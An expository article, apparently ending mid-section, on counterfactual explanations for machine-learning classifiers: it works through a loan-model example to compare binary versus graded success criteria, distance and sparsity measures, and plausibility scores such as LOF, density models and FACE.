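# Counterfactual explanations for supervised models: binary flips and graded scores

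## What a counterfactual explanation says

A counterfactual explanation states how an input to a trained model would have had to differ for the model to give a different output. In the standard example, a bank's model rejects a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that the model would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the method with this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They had in mind a person subject to an automated decision, who might want to understand it, contest it or get a better result next time. They argued that none of these aims requires an account of the model's internal workings, which in a modern neural network can involve millions of interacting variables and which companies have reasons to keep secret.

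In 2013, David Martens and Foster Provost developed an earlier form of the idea, looking for words whose removal from a web page would stop a classifier from labelling it "adult". Their technique worked only on documents, and only by deleting words. The 2017 version applied to any numerical features and was aimed at European data protection law. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22, that a national court could find it sufficient for a credit-scoring company to tell a person the extent to which different data would have led to a different result.

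### From features to a decision

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. The input is a list of features, such as income and debt, and the model is trained on labelled examples, such as past loans marked as repaid or not. Most classifiers compute a number from the features, called the score, and compare it with a fixed threshold to decide the label (approve or refuse).

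A small loan model makes this concrete. It uses income (0 to 100) and debt (0 to 50), both in thousands of pounds, years in the current job (0 to 20), and housing, which is either rent or own. It first adds these up with weights:

z = 0.08 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.10 × job years + 0.4 (if home owner) − 4

Then it converts z to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and approves the loan if p is at least 0.5. Since the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, it approves the loan whenever z is zero or higher and rejects it whenever z is negative.

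Suppose an applicant rents and has an income of 40, a debt of 20 and 2 years in the job. The sum is 3.2 − 2.0 + 0.2 − 4 = −2.6, which gives p = 0.069, so the predicted label is refusal. This applicant is the explained instance, written x. If only income changes, p reaches 0.5 at an income of 72.5. That point lies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes.

### How much of the model a method can see

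Anyone looking for a counterfactual has to find out how the model responds to changed inputs, and how hard that is depends on access.

A method with access to gradients can compute the slope of the score in every direction. At the applicant's position, one more unit of income raises p by about 0.005 and one more unit of debt lowers it by about 0.006, so the method can identify the useful directions before testing any altered applications. This works only for models whose score changes smoothly. A decision tree's score changes in jumps and is flat between them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

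A method with access to scores can submit any altered application and get p back. It has to find the slope by trial, but a query with an income of 45 shows that p rises from 0.069 to 0.10. If the method has access only to labels, the same query returns "refuse", as before.

The usual terms don't clearly separate the last two cases. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, sort methods by whether they need the model's complete internals, its gradients or only its prediction function. They call a model a black box when only its prediction function is available, but that function can return either a score or only a label. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023), in *counterfactuals*, the paper on their software package of that name, distinguish the two. They had to extend one older method, built for models that output only a class, to make it work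 with probabilities.

Black-box methods are attractive because they run on any model and don't require anyone to disclose it. They are still a slightly odd default for explanations. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that people who explain a model can more realistically expect access to its internals than people who attack it, yet research on explanations leans toward black-box methods and research on attacks leans toward methods that need that access.

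### A fact about the model

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned score p′ if those variables had taken other values and all the rest had stayed constant. The definition is in terms of scores, and a changed label is a special case. In one of their examples, a neural network predicts diabetes risk between 0 and 1, and the explanation states what would have to be different for a woman to have a risk score of 0.5. They found these explanations by minimising a loss that combines the gap to the target score with the distance from the original input.

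An altered input that a method considers is a candidate, written x′, and a candidate that receives the desired prediction is a counterfactual. Here are five candidates for the loan applicant:

| | Income | Debt | Job years | Housing | z | p | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 40 | 20 | 2 | rent | −2.60 | 0.069 | refuse |
| c1 | 73 | 20 | 2 | rent | 0.04 | 0.51 | approve |
| c2 | 80 | 20 | 2 | rent | 0.60 | 0.65 | approve |
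| c3 | 65 | 4 | 2 | rent | 1.00 | 0.73 | approve |
| c4 | 71 | 20 | 2 | rent | −0.12 | 0.47 | refuse |
| c5 | 45 | 20 | 2 | rent | −2.20 | 0.10 | refuse |

So c1, c2 and c3 are counterfactuals, while c4 and c5 are failed attempts. c1 means that the model would have approved this applicant at an income of 73, with the same debt, job and housing. Anyone with access to the model can check this by typing in 73. That is an advantage over methods that fit a simple formula to the model's behaviour near x and describe the formula, which may be wrong about the model. A counterfactual uses the model's actual predictions, which is why the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes counterfactual explanations as always truthful about the underlying model.

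A counterfactual explanation can be true without being complete. Wachter and colleagues used law school data in which others had found bias against Black students. They trained a network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then asked what changes would give each student an average prediction. In their example, the counterfactuals changed both exam score and race for the Black students, but only exam score for the white students. If the search makes no unnecessary changes, a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the prediction depends on race. But one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, just as c1 leaves debt unchanged although debt clearly matters.

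A counterfactual also isn't usually the nearest point with a different label. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls such a nearest point a "strong counterfactual". It guarantees that every input closer to x has the same label as x. A weak counterfactual is any point with a different label. Practical methods return weak counterfactuals because they search locally and stop when they find one. c1 is weak because an income of 72.5 would already have been enough to change the label.

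The same paper counts an explanation as informative if learning it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could still be, where complexity means, roughly, how well functions from the set can fit random labels. It finds that counterfactual explanations are not informative if all one knows is that the score is a differentiable function of the features, but that they become informative once there is a limit on how fast the score can change. In the loan example, someone who knows that z is a weighted sum can conclude from a refusal at 40 and an approval at 73 that the model would also approve at 74, but someone who knows nothing about the formula cannot.

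### Why it need not be a fact about the world

Wachter and colleagues took their definition from the philosophy of knowledge, where one test of a belief is whether the person would give it up if it were false. In their version, a fact q explains someone's belief in p if the person would not have believed p had q been different. Their example is somebody who believes a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign correctly explains the belief, even though it has nothing to do with trustworthiness.

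The gap matters more with a loan model, because people are likely to treat the explanation as advice. (Researchers call the actions that would reverse a decision "algorithmic recourse".) *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The model approves a loan when salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. If only one feature changes, the counterfactual is either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people in this applicant's position save 30% of what they earn. A raise to $85,000 then adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough for approval, since 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The $100,000 figure is correct about the model, but an applicant who took it as advice would aim for a salary $15,000 higher than necessary.

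The error can also run in the other direction. Karimi and colleagues imagine rice farmers who learn that a higher field would raise the predicted yield. They move uphill, but the air is colder there, and the prediction doesn't change. Something similar can happen to the loan applicant if the raise to 73 comes from a new employer. Job years drop from 2 to 0, z falls to −0.16, p is 0.46, and the application is rejected again. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing the features in the counterfactual leads to the counterfactual only if those features don't affect others.

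Advice that changes the model's prediction may not make the person any better qualified. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) observes that existing recourse methods typically aim only to change the prediction, so gaming the model counts as success. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) gives an example from hiring, where programmers can improve their profiles with software that automatically generates daily code contributions, without learning anything.

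This objection is decisive against reading c1 as "earn 73 and you will get the loan". It matters much less to someone who wants to know whether the bank has the facts right. If the file shows a debt of 20 and the true figure is 4, correcting that entry changes nothing else, so it is sensible to treat the features as independent. Wachter and colleagues made this argument, and added that accurate causal models are difficult to build and even harder to explain to a lay audience. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) likewise describes the common view as treating features as inputs to a fixed classifier that can be changed independently. According to Dandl and colleagues, most methods disregard causal structure because it is rarely known.

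### One refusal, many counterfactuals

The loan applicant has far more than three counterfactuals. If features take only whole-number values, there are about 216,000 possible applications. The model approves roughly 74,000 of them, and each is a true answer to what would have led to approval. Some are useless to this applicant. If income cannot change from 40, for example, c1 and c2 are correct but do not help. At that income, paying off the whole debt is not enough (p = 0.35), and neither is buying a home (p = 0.10), but paying off the debt and staying in the job for six more years brings p to exactly 0.5.

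Critics have objected that a single decision can have many counterfactual explanations. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) argues that this is not necessarily a problem. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several diverse counterfactuals, because a single one may depend on something the person cannot change.

*A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (Kinjo, 2026) uses the standard short definition of a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to the input that produces the desired prediction. This definition alone settles very little, because "smallest" has no meaning until someone chooses how to measure change. Methods that measure it differently can return different valid counterfactuals for the same person and model, which *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) discusses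 as the "disagreement problem". *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) reports that even very similar methods can produce counterfactuals that differ significantly. Returning several counterfactuals makes it more likely that one will suit the applicant's unstated preferences, but a method that returns five still needs a rule for choosing them from some 74,000.

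## Success as a changed label and as a matter of degree

Any rule for choosing among those applications has to start with what counts as a success. The usual test is the label. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, state the classic definition as an optimisation problem with a constraint:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to h(x′) = y′

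Here d measures the size of the change, h(x′) is the label the model gives the candidate, and y′ is the desired label. In the loan example, c1 meets the constraint, while c4 and c5 fail it equally, even though c4 misses approval by an income of 1.5 and c5 by 27.5. Expressed as a score, the constraint is 1 if the candidate gets the desired label and 0 otherwise. Spagnol, Sokol and colleagues (2024) call this a hard score in *Counterfactual Explanations for Clustering Models*. They use "soft score" for a graded score, which can also take values in between.

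The constrained problem is difficult to solve exactly. Spooner, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models*, prove that even deciding whether any input reaches a given set of outputs is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Many methods therefore drop the constraint and add a penalty for missing the target:

minimise λ × loss(x′) + d(x, x′)

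The loss measures how badly the candidate fails, and λ sets how much failure matters compared with distance. The loss can still be hard, with 1 for the wrong label and 0 for the right one. The objective then equals λ for the unchanged application, and equals the distance from x for the nearest counterfactual. If only income changes and distance is the change divided by 100, the nearest counterfactual is 0.325 away. That counterfactual minimizes the objective if λ is above 0.325, and the unchanged application does if λ is below 0.325.

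### Graded losses

Wachter and colleagues used the squared gap between the model's score and a target score:

loss = (f(x′) − y′)²

They solved the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the score was close enough to the target.

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a method called DiCE, which uses a hinge loss:

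loss = max(0, 1 − s × logit(f(x′)))

The sign s is 1 if the desired class is 1, and −1 if it is 0. The logit is the input to the sigmoid. In the loan model the logit is z, so the loss for approval is max(0, 1 − z).

Dandl and colleagues define the loss with a target interval, which is [0.5, 1] for approval. The loss is zero if f(x′) lies inside the interval, and otherwise it is the distance from f(x′) to the nearer endpoint. The same formula works for regression models, which predict a number such as a house price instead of a class.

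That gap can also be turned into a closeness score between 0 and 1. A candidate inside the target range gets 1, and any other candidate gets 1 minus the ratio of its gap to the gap at x. BayCon, which searches with Bayesian optimisation, scores regression candidates roughly this way but gives classification candidates only a hard score.

Here are the values for c5, c4 and c1, with c3 added because it lies well inside the approved region. Higher values are better for the hard score and closeness, and lower values for the rest.

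| | c5 (p = 0.10) | c4 (p = 0.47) | c1 (p = 0.51) | c3 (p = 0.73) | Where it is flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | everywhere except the jump at p = 0.5 |
| Squared gap to 1 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.07 | nowhere, but nearly flat when p is close to 0 or 1 |
| Squared gap to 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | at p = 0.5, and nearly flat when p is close to 0 or 1 |
| DiCE's hinge loss | 3.20 | 1.12 | 0.96 | 0 | from z = 1 (p = 0.73) upwards |
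| Distance to [0.5, 1] | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | from p = 0.5 upwards |
| Closeness to [0.5, 1] | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1 | 1 | from p = 0.5 upwards |

Unlike the other measures, the squared gap to 0.5 ranks c4, which the model refuses, above c3, which the model approves, because it penalises overshooting the target as much as falling short. This makes sense if someone wants to know what would produce a score of 0.5, as in the diabetes example, but not if they want to know what would get the loan approved.

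### How the loss changes the answer

The choice of loss also affects which candidate the method returns. Suppose again that only income can change and that distance is the change divided by 100.

With the squared gap to 1, the result depends heavily on λ. At λ = 0.5 the objective is lowest when the application is unchanged. At λ = 1 it is lowest at an income of about 83, and at λ = 10 it is lowest at 100, the highest value allowed, although 72.5 would have been enough. Mothilal and colleagues chose the hinge loss to avoid this. They point out that a valid counterfactual only has to pass the threshold, and that rewarding scores near 1 encourages unnecessarily large changes. In their experiments, losses such as the absolute gap, unlike the hinge loss, sometimes pushed continuous features to their extreme values.

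With the hinge loss, the search on the loan model stops at an income of 85 for any λ above 0.125. This limits the overshoot but doesn't remove it, because the loss reaches zero only at z = 1.

The squared gap to 0.5 has the opposite problem, because its minimum always falls slightly short of the boundary. Near the boundary, the loss becomes almost flat while the distance penalty keeps rising at the same rate. Even at λ = 100, the minimum is at an income of about 72.4, where p is 0.4975 and the label is still a refusal. A method that uses this loss needs a target slightly above the threshold or a separate check of the label.

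The distance to [0.5, 1] gives exactly 72.5 when λ is above about 0.75. Below that, the minimum is no change. Kinjo defends using a fixed λ anyway, partly because the exact constraint may have no solution for some models, whereas a penalty always returns a result, though that result may not be a counterfactual.

### Guiding a search and ranking its results

So far the loss has only guided the search. A method that has tried c4 and c5 must choose which to build on. Every graded score in the table ranks c4 ahead of c5, while the hard score is 0 for both.

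The hard score can't rank the finished candidates, because c1, c2 and c3 all score 1. Any order among them has to come from something else, such as distance from the original input or the number of changed features. The distance to [0.5, 1] doesn't separate them either, because it is graded during the search but 0 for every candidate that succeeds. The squared gap to 1 ranks c3 first and c1 last. This assumes that a higher approval score is better even after approval.

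Spagnol and colleagues objected to hard scores with ranking in mind. They were explaining clustering models, which sort unlabelled data into groups, and noted that checking whether a candidate had moved to the target group gives only a yes or no. One of their replacements measures how close the candidate is to the centre of the target group, so it can rank candidates already inside the group.

Many methods search with a graded score but judge success by whether the candidate has the desired label. DiCE minimises its hinge loss by gradient descent, but it stops only when the loss has converged and the candidate has the desired label, or after 5,000 steps. Mothilal and colleagues report validity as the share of requested examples that are unique and have a score above 0.5. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) likewise defines the goal as f(x′) = 1, where f returns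 a label, and describes DiCE's loss as a way to encourage the flip.

A method can use graded guidance even when it has access only to the model's labels. *FlowCF* (Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, 2026) assumes no access to the model's probabilities, so it trains a second network to reproduce the model's labels and applies DiCE's hinge loss to that network's output. Because the scores come from the second network, they may be wrong about how close a candidate is to the original model's boundary.

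### Several classes, exact ties and predicted numbers

"A different label" and "the desired label" mean the same thing with two classes, but not with three. Suppose a loan model can refuse an application, approve it or send it for manual review. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) defines a counterfactual by h(x′) ≠ h(x), so a move from refusal to review is a success. Under Artelt and colleagues' definition, with approval as the target, the same move is a failure.

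Graded scores have the same ambiguity. If the probability of refusal falls from 0.60 to 0.40 and all of the difference goes to review, a score based on leaving the original class improves even though approval is no more likely. The interval [0.5, 1] can also be too strict when there are three classes. A candidate with probabilities of 0.40 for approval, 0.35 for review and 0.25 for refusal is approved if the model picks the most likely class, but its approval probability is still 0.10 below the interval.

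Whether a score exactly at the threshold counts as a success depends on the definition. The loan model approves the application with an income of 72.5, which has a p of exactly 0.5. Mothilal and colleagues' validity formula would count it as a failure because it requires a score strictly above 0.5.

Regression is harder because there is no label to flip. If a model sets credit limits and gives someone £5,000, almost any change to the input will change the output slightly, and a counterfactual with a limit of £5,001 explains very little. One fix is to require the output to change by at least ε. Spooner and colleagues object that this is brittle. If the output rises very slowly over a wide range of incomes, a slightly larger ε can move the nearest successful counterfactual much further from x, and there is no way to know in advance which ε is better. A threshold also treats every candidate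 beyond it as equally successful.

They propose a score that peaks at a chosen distance from the original prediction. For increases, it is

u² × e^(−u²), where u = (f(x′) − f(x)) / w

and w is the size of the increase that counts as ideal. With w = £2,000, a limit of £6,000 scores 0.19, £7,000 scores 0.37 and £9,000 scores 0.07. Someone still has to choose w, so the arbitrary choice hasn't gone away. But a small change in w changes these scores only slightly, whereas a small change in ε can turn a success into a failure.

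### Explanations that succeed by not flipping

A semifactual explanation describes a change that would not have altered the outcome. c4 is a failed counterfactual but a good semifactual, because the model would have refused the loan even if the applicant had earned 71.

Artelt and colleagues report that "even if" explanations have no universally accepted formal definition. One version looks for the largest change that keeps the label, but they note that this makes sense only for categorical features. The loan example shows why. The model still refuses if income rises by 32 to 72 or falls by 40 to 0, so this version selects the fall to 0. The resulting explanation, "Even if you had earned nothing", is true but useless. Other versions rule this out by requiring that the change not move the candidate further from the boundary.

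Another version finds the smallest set of feature values that guarantees the outcome whatever the other features are. For this applicant, an income of 40 and a debt of 20 guarantee a refusal, because even a homeowner with 20 years in the job would have z = −0.4 with that income and debt.

A semifactual must therefore keep the original label, which reverses the hard test to h(x′) = h(x). A graded score cannot replace that test, but it can show how close the candidate came to approval.

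### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, to make a model misclassify it. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) formulates the search for adversarial examples and the search for counterfactuals as the same optimisation problem, which is to find the input closest to x that the network assigns to a different target class. Wachter and colleagues had already called one adversarial attack "a counterfactual by a different name". In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and derived upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

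*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* argues that two properties still separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples: their relationship to the true label, and how far they may be from the original input. The first is easier to see in the loan example. Whether the model's approval of c1 is a mistake depends on whether a person with those features would repay. If they would, the approval is correct and c1 hasn't fooled the model. None of the formulas above include the true label, so neither a hard nor a graded score can distinguish a correct approval from a mistaken one.

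In practice, adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations often look different because their distance functions differ. Wachter and colleagues observed that most attack methods make small changes to many variables, whereas an explanation should change only a few. In images, those small changes can be barely visible yet produce a completely different label. They suggested that this happens because the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real ones, and concluded that whether a counterfactual is possible matters at least as much as how close it is.

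### Validity as a share of flips

Recent papers still mostly report success as a count of labels. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi define validity as

validity = (1/n) × Σ I(f(x′ᵢ) = 1)

where I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The benchmark by Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, likewise uses a success rate for classification, but for regression it reports the average gap between the prediction and a target value.

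The count doesn't show how far the failures fell short, and it can distort the other figures too. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi compute distance and sparsity over valid counterfactuals only. This is reasonable, since a short distance to a failed candidate is useless, but it means that methods with different validity are averaged over different people. On their credit default data, the older method REVISE has an average numerical distance of 0.226, against 0.582 for DiCoFlex. But REVISE succeeded for only 22% of the people, while DiCoFlex succeeded for all of them. If those 22% were the easy cases, the comparison unfairly favors REVISE.

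Kinjo is an exception, and reports both each explanation's loss and the probability of success within a tolerance. For binary outcomes the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is −log p when the target is approval. The loss is 0.75 for c4 and 2.3 for c5, whereas a share of flips would count both equally as failures.

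## Proximity, sparsity and plausibility

Most methods use three goals besides the label to choose among the roughly 74,000 applications that the loan model approves. Proximity is how close a candidate is to the explained instance, sparsity is how few features it changes, and plausibility is how well it fits the distribution of real data. There are several ways to measure each.

### Distance from the original input

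The two simplest distances both start from the change in each feature. L1 distance, also known as Manhattan distance, adds up the sizes of the changes. L2 distance, or Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of their squares:

L1 = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ|

L2 = √( Σ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² )

Candidate c1 raises income by 33, so its L1 and L2 distances are both 33. Candidate c3 raises income by 25 and lowers debt by 16, which gives an L1 distance of 41 and an L2 distance of 29.7. So c1 is nearer under L1 and c3 under L2.

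Both distances also depend on the units. If the bank recorded debt in pounds and income in thousands of pounds, c3's change in debt would count as 16,000, and c1 would be nearer under either distance.

Wachter and colleagues had this problem with their law school data. They first used unscaled squared L2 distance, so a change of one grade point added as much distance as a change of one exam point, although grades have a much narrower range. The search therefore changed the grades. To get an average prediction, a student with a grade average of 3.7 would have needed −1.6, and another with 2.7 would have needed 8.4. When they divided each squared difference by the feature's standard deviation, the required grade averages became 3.5 and 2.9, and most of the change was in the exam score.

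They ended up recommending L1 distance with each change divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

The MAD of income is the median gap between each person's income and the median income. A few extreme values can inflate a standard deviation but barely affect the MAD. A change in a feature adds less to the distance if people in the data vary a lot on that feature. With this distance, the law school counterfactuals left grades unchanged.

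Dividing by the MAD can fail for yes-or-no features. If most applicants rent, the median applicant is a renter, more than half of applicants are at zero distance from the median, and the MAD is zero. The formula then divides by zero, so a method needs another rule for housing.

Gower distance, which dates from 1971, handles both types of feature. It is an average over the features:

d(x, x′) = (1/m) × Σ δⱼ

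Here m is the number of features. For a numerical feature, δ is the size of the change divided by the feature's range in the data. For a categorical feature, δ is 0 if the category stays the same and 1 if it changes. The distance for c1 is (33/100 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.0825, and the distance for c3 is (25/100 + 16/50 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.1425.

The table compares these measures. For the MAD column, suppose incomes cluster tightly, with a MAD of 5, while debts are spread evenly from 0 to 50, which gives a MAD of 12.5.

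| | Change from x | L1 | L2 | L1 scaled by MAD | Gower | Features unchanged | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | income +33 | 33 | 33 | 6.60 | 0.0825 | 3/4 | approve |
| c2 | income +40 | 40 | 40 | 8.00 | 0.10 | 3/4 | approve |
| c3 | income +25, debt −16 | 41 | 29.7 | 6.28 | 0.1425 | 2/4 | approve |
| c4 | income +31 | 31 | 31 | 6.20 | 0.0775 | 3/4 | refuse |
| c5 | income +5 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.0125 | 3/4 | refuse |

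Of the three counterfactuals, c3 is the nearest in two columns and the furthest in the other two. Candidate c5 is the nearest of all the candidates under every measure, but only because it hardly changes anything.

Gower distance is common in this field, and BayCon uses it, but dividing by the range makes it sensitive to outliers. If a single applicant owed 500, the range of debt would be 500 instead of 50, and c3's distance would drop from 0.1425 to 0.0705. c3 would then be nearer than c1, although neither candidate nor the model had changed.

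Gower distance also tends to give categorical features too much weight. *Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables* (2019) explains that this happens because a categorical difference is always 0 or 1, the smallest or largest value possible, while most numerical differences lie in between. In the loan example, moving from renting to owning adds as much distance as raising income from 0 to 100, even though it affects the model's output only as much as an extra 5 of income.

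Van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased mixed variables distance*, measured how the average difference between two values of a numerical feature depends on the feature's distribution. In simulated samples of 500 values, the average difference, scaled by the range, was 0.33 for evenly spread values, 0.19 for a normal distribution and 0.09 for a heavily skewed one. By comparison, two random people differ by 0.5 on average on a yes-or-no feature that splits the population in half. If incomes were as skewed as the last of the simulated distributions, housing would contribute more than five times as much as income to a typical distance.

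They fix this by dividing each feature's difference by its average over pairs of people, so that every feature contributes equally on average. The choice of units then no longer affects the distance, but equal contributions aren't necessarily what an applicant wants. None of these distances measures how hard it is to earn more or pay off a debt. Wachter and colleagues called their own distance a "sensible first choice" and expected people to refine it for the subject and task.

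### Few changes

Papers usually measure sparsity by counting the features that differ between x and x′. Some report the count, and others divide it by the total number of features. *COUNTARFACTUALS* (Dandl, Blesch and colleagues, 2024) uses the divided count, so a lower sparsity value is better in its formula. The table above uses the share of unchanged features, so a higher value is better there.

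Counting changed features ignores how large the changes are. Candidates c1, c2, c4 and c5 each change one of the four features, but c2 raises income eight times as much as c5. A shift in debt from 20 to 19.99 also counts as a full change, even if it is only a side effect of the search's arithmetic.

Counts are also awkward for gradient-based search, because they don't change smoothly with small steps. Many methods minimise L1 distance instead, since it tends to produce few changes. In the loan model, for example, the applicant has to raise z by 2.6 to win approval. Raising z by 1 adds 0.125 to the range-scaled L1 distance if the applicant changes income, 0.2 if they change debt and 0.5 if they change job years. These rates stay the same however large the change is, so changing only income gives the smallest distance.

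Under L2 distance, the more a feature has already changed, the more a further change adds to the distance. The first small change in each feature adds almost nothing, so the nearest solution spreads the changes over all of them. This table shows the nearest point on the decision boundary under four distances, to one decimal place, with housing held fixed. The MADs for income and debt are the same as before, and the MAD for job years is 5.

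| Distance | Income | Debt | Job years | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gower (range-scaled L1) | 72.5 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| L1 scaled by MAD | 40 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| L2 scaled by range | 62.4 | 13.0 | 3.1 | 3 |
| L2 without scaling | 47.9 | 10.2 | 11.8 | 3 |

The second row shows that minimising L1 distance doesn't always change the fewest features. With that scaling, reducing debt raises z the most per unit of distance, but paying off all 20 raises it by only 2.0. The remaining 0.6 comes from job years, the next most effective feature. The total distance is 2.8, compared with 6.5 for changing income alone, so minimising L1 distance selects the two-feature counterfactual even though a one-feature counterfactual exists.

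Depending on the distance, the explanation is about income, about debt and time in the job, or about a bit of everything.

### Resemblance to real data

A candidate can be close to x and differ in only one feature, yet still describe nobody who exists. Suppose income and years in the job have a correlation of 0.8 in the data. Someone with a much higher income but the same two years in the job would then be unusual, even if both values are common on their own. Measures that treat features separately, including all those above, don't detect such unusual combinations.

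Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) suggests it for this reason. If S is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, the formula is

d(x, x′) = √( (x − x′)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x′) )

With a correlation of 0.8 between income and job years, raising income alone by two standard deviations gives a distance of 3.3. If job years also rise by 1.6 standard deviations, the distance falls to 2.0. The second change is larger and less sparse, but it is more plausible because it follows the pattern in the data.

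Mahalanobis distance still measures how far a candidate is from x. Plausibility measures compare the candidate with other people in the data, and the simplest is the average distance to its k nearest neighbours. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) use L1 distance and five neighbours. They report that such metrics generally correlate only weakly with people's ratings. MOC, a search method that treats proximity, sparsity and plausibility as separate objectives, uses Gower distance and one neighbour by default.

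With a single neighbour, a candidate can score well by being close to one odd record, or even to x itself if x is in the data. Dandl and colleagues point out that this can lead the search into a gap between two dense groups of people. A candidate there is near the edge of one group, so its nearest neighbour isn't far away, but almost nobody is like it.

#### Local Outlier Factor

A distance that is normal in one part of the data can be suspicious in another. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with 502 points, of which 400 form a loose cluster, 100 form a dense cluster and two are outliers. One outlier is just outside the dense cluster. The points in the loose cluster are further from their nearest neighbours than this outlier is from the dense cluster, so any fixed distance cut-off that flags the outlier also flags the loose cluster.

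Their solution, Local Outlier Factor (LOF), compares the density around a point p with the density around its neighbours. It has three steps:

1. Measure the reachability distance from p to each of its k nearest neighbours. For a neighbour o, this is the larger of two numbers: the actual distance between p and o, and the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour. Using the larger number smooths out random variation among points that are very close together.
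2. Calculate the local density of p, which is 1 divided by the average reachability distance.
3. Divide each neighbour's local density by the local density of p, and average the results.

A LOF close to 1 means that p is about as crowded as its neighbours. Suppose a loan candidate has an average reachability distance of 0.06, while each of its neighbours has an average of 0.02. The candidate's LOF is 3, so it looks like an outlier. If the neighbours' averages were also 0.06, its LOF would be 1.

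Breunig and colleagues developed LOF because earlier methods classified each point as either an outlier or not, and they thought it was more meaningful to measure the degree. Some counterfactual methods turn LOF back into a yes-or-no test. *ACE* (2025) gives a candidate no penalty if its LOF is below a threshold, typically 1.5, and an infinite penalty otherwise. With a threshold of 1.5, it penalizes a candidate at 1.49 no more than one at 1.0, but rules out one at 1.51. BayCon also filters out outliers.

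No single threshold suits every dataset, because a LOF of 1.5 can be normal where density varies a lot. Flaws in the chosen distance measure also affect LOF. Because LOF compares density only locally, a candidate among a few scattered and very unusual applicants can get a LOF near 1.

#### Density models

Another approach is to train a second model that estimates how likely any combination of features is. Papers often report the result as a negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is −log p(x′). Lower is better, and a candidate whose NLL is 1 lower than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

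Furman and colleagues fit a masked autoregressive flow, a type of neural network, to data labelled with the classifier's predictions. The network estimates how typical a candidate is of its target class. A candidate that the classifier approves can therefore score badly if it looks like a typical refused applicant.

Dandl and colleagues use adversarial random forests, which they consider better suited to tables that mix numbers and categories. They make synthetic people by drawing each feature separately, which destroys all correlations between features, then train a random forest to distinguish the synthetic people from the real ones. The forest's branches divide the data into small groups. Drawing new synthetic people within those groups restores some of the correlations, and the process repeats until the forest can no longer separate the two. The final groups give an estimate of the density.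 The researchers tested plausibility on synthetic datasets because nobody knows the true density of real data.

The main weakness of using a density model to score plausibility is that the score is only as good as the model. Scores are also hard to compare between studies because they depend on the units of the data. If a bank records income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, the density of every application falls by a factor of 1,000 and every negative log-likelihood (NLL) rises by 6.9, although the applications are no less plausible.

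### Paths through dense regions

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) argued in *FACE* that a counterfactual should be realistic and that the person should be able to reach it. They described four counterfactuals for x. A is the closest to x and B is far from the decision boundary, but both are in regions with few real people. C and D are in dense regions. C is closer to x than D is, but an empty region separates it from x. They considered D the best explanation because a chain of real examples leads to it from x.

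Their method, FACE, finds such chains with a graph:

1. Make each person in the data a node.
2. Connect two people if the distance between them is below a limit ε and a person could move from one position to the other. A rule written in advance can forbid moves such as becoming younger.
3. Give each connection a length, which is the distance multiplied by a penalty for low density at its midpoint. In their toy experiment the penalty was −log(density).
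4. Mark as targets everyone whose predicted score and density are both high enough.
5. Find the shortest path from x to a target.

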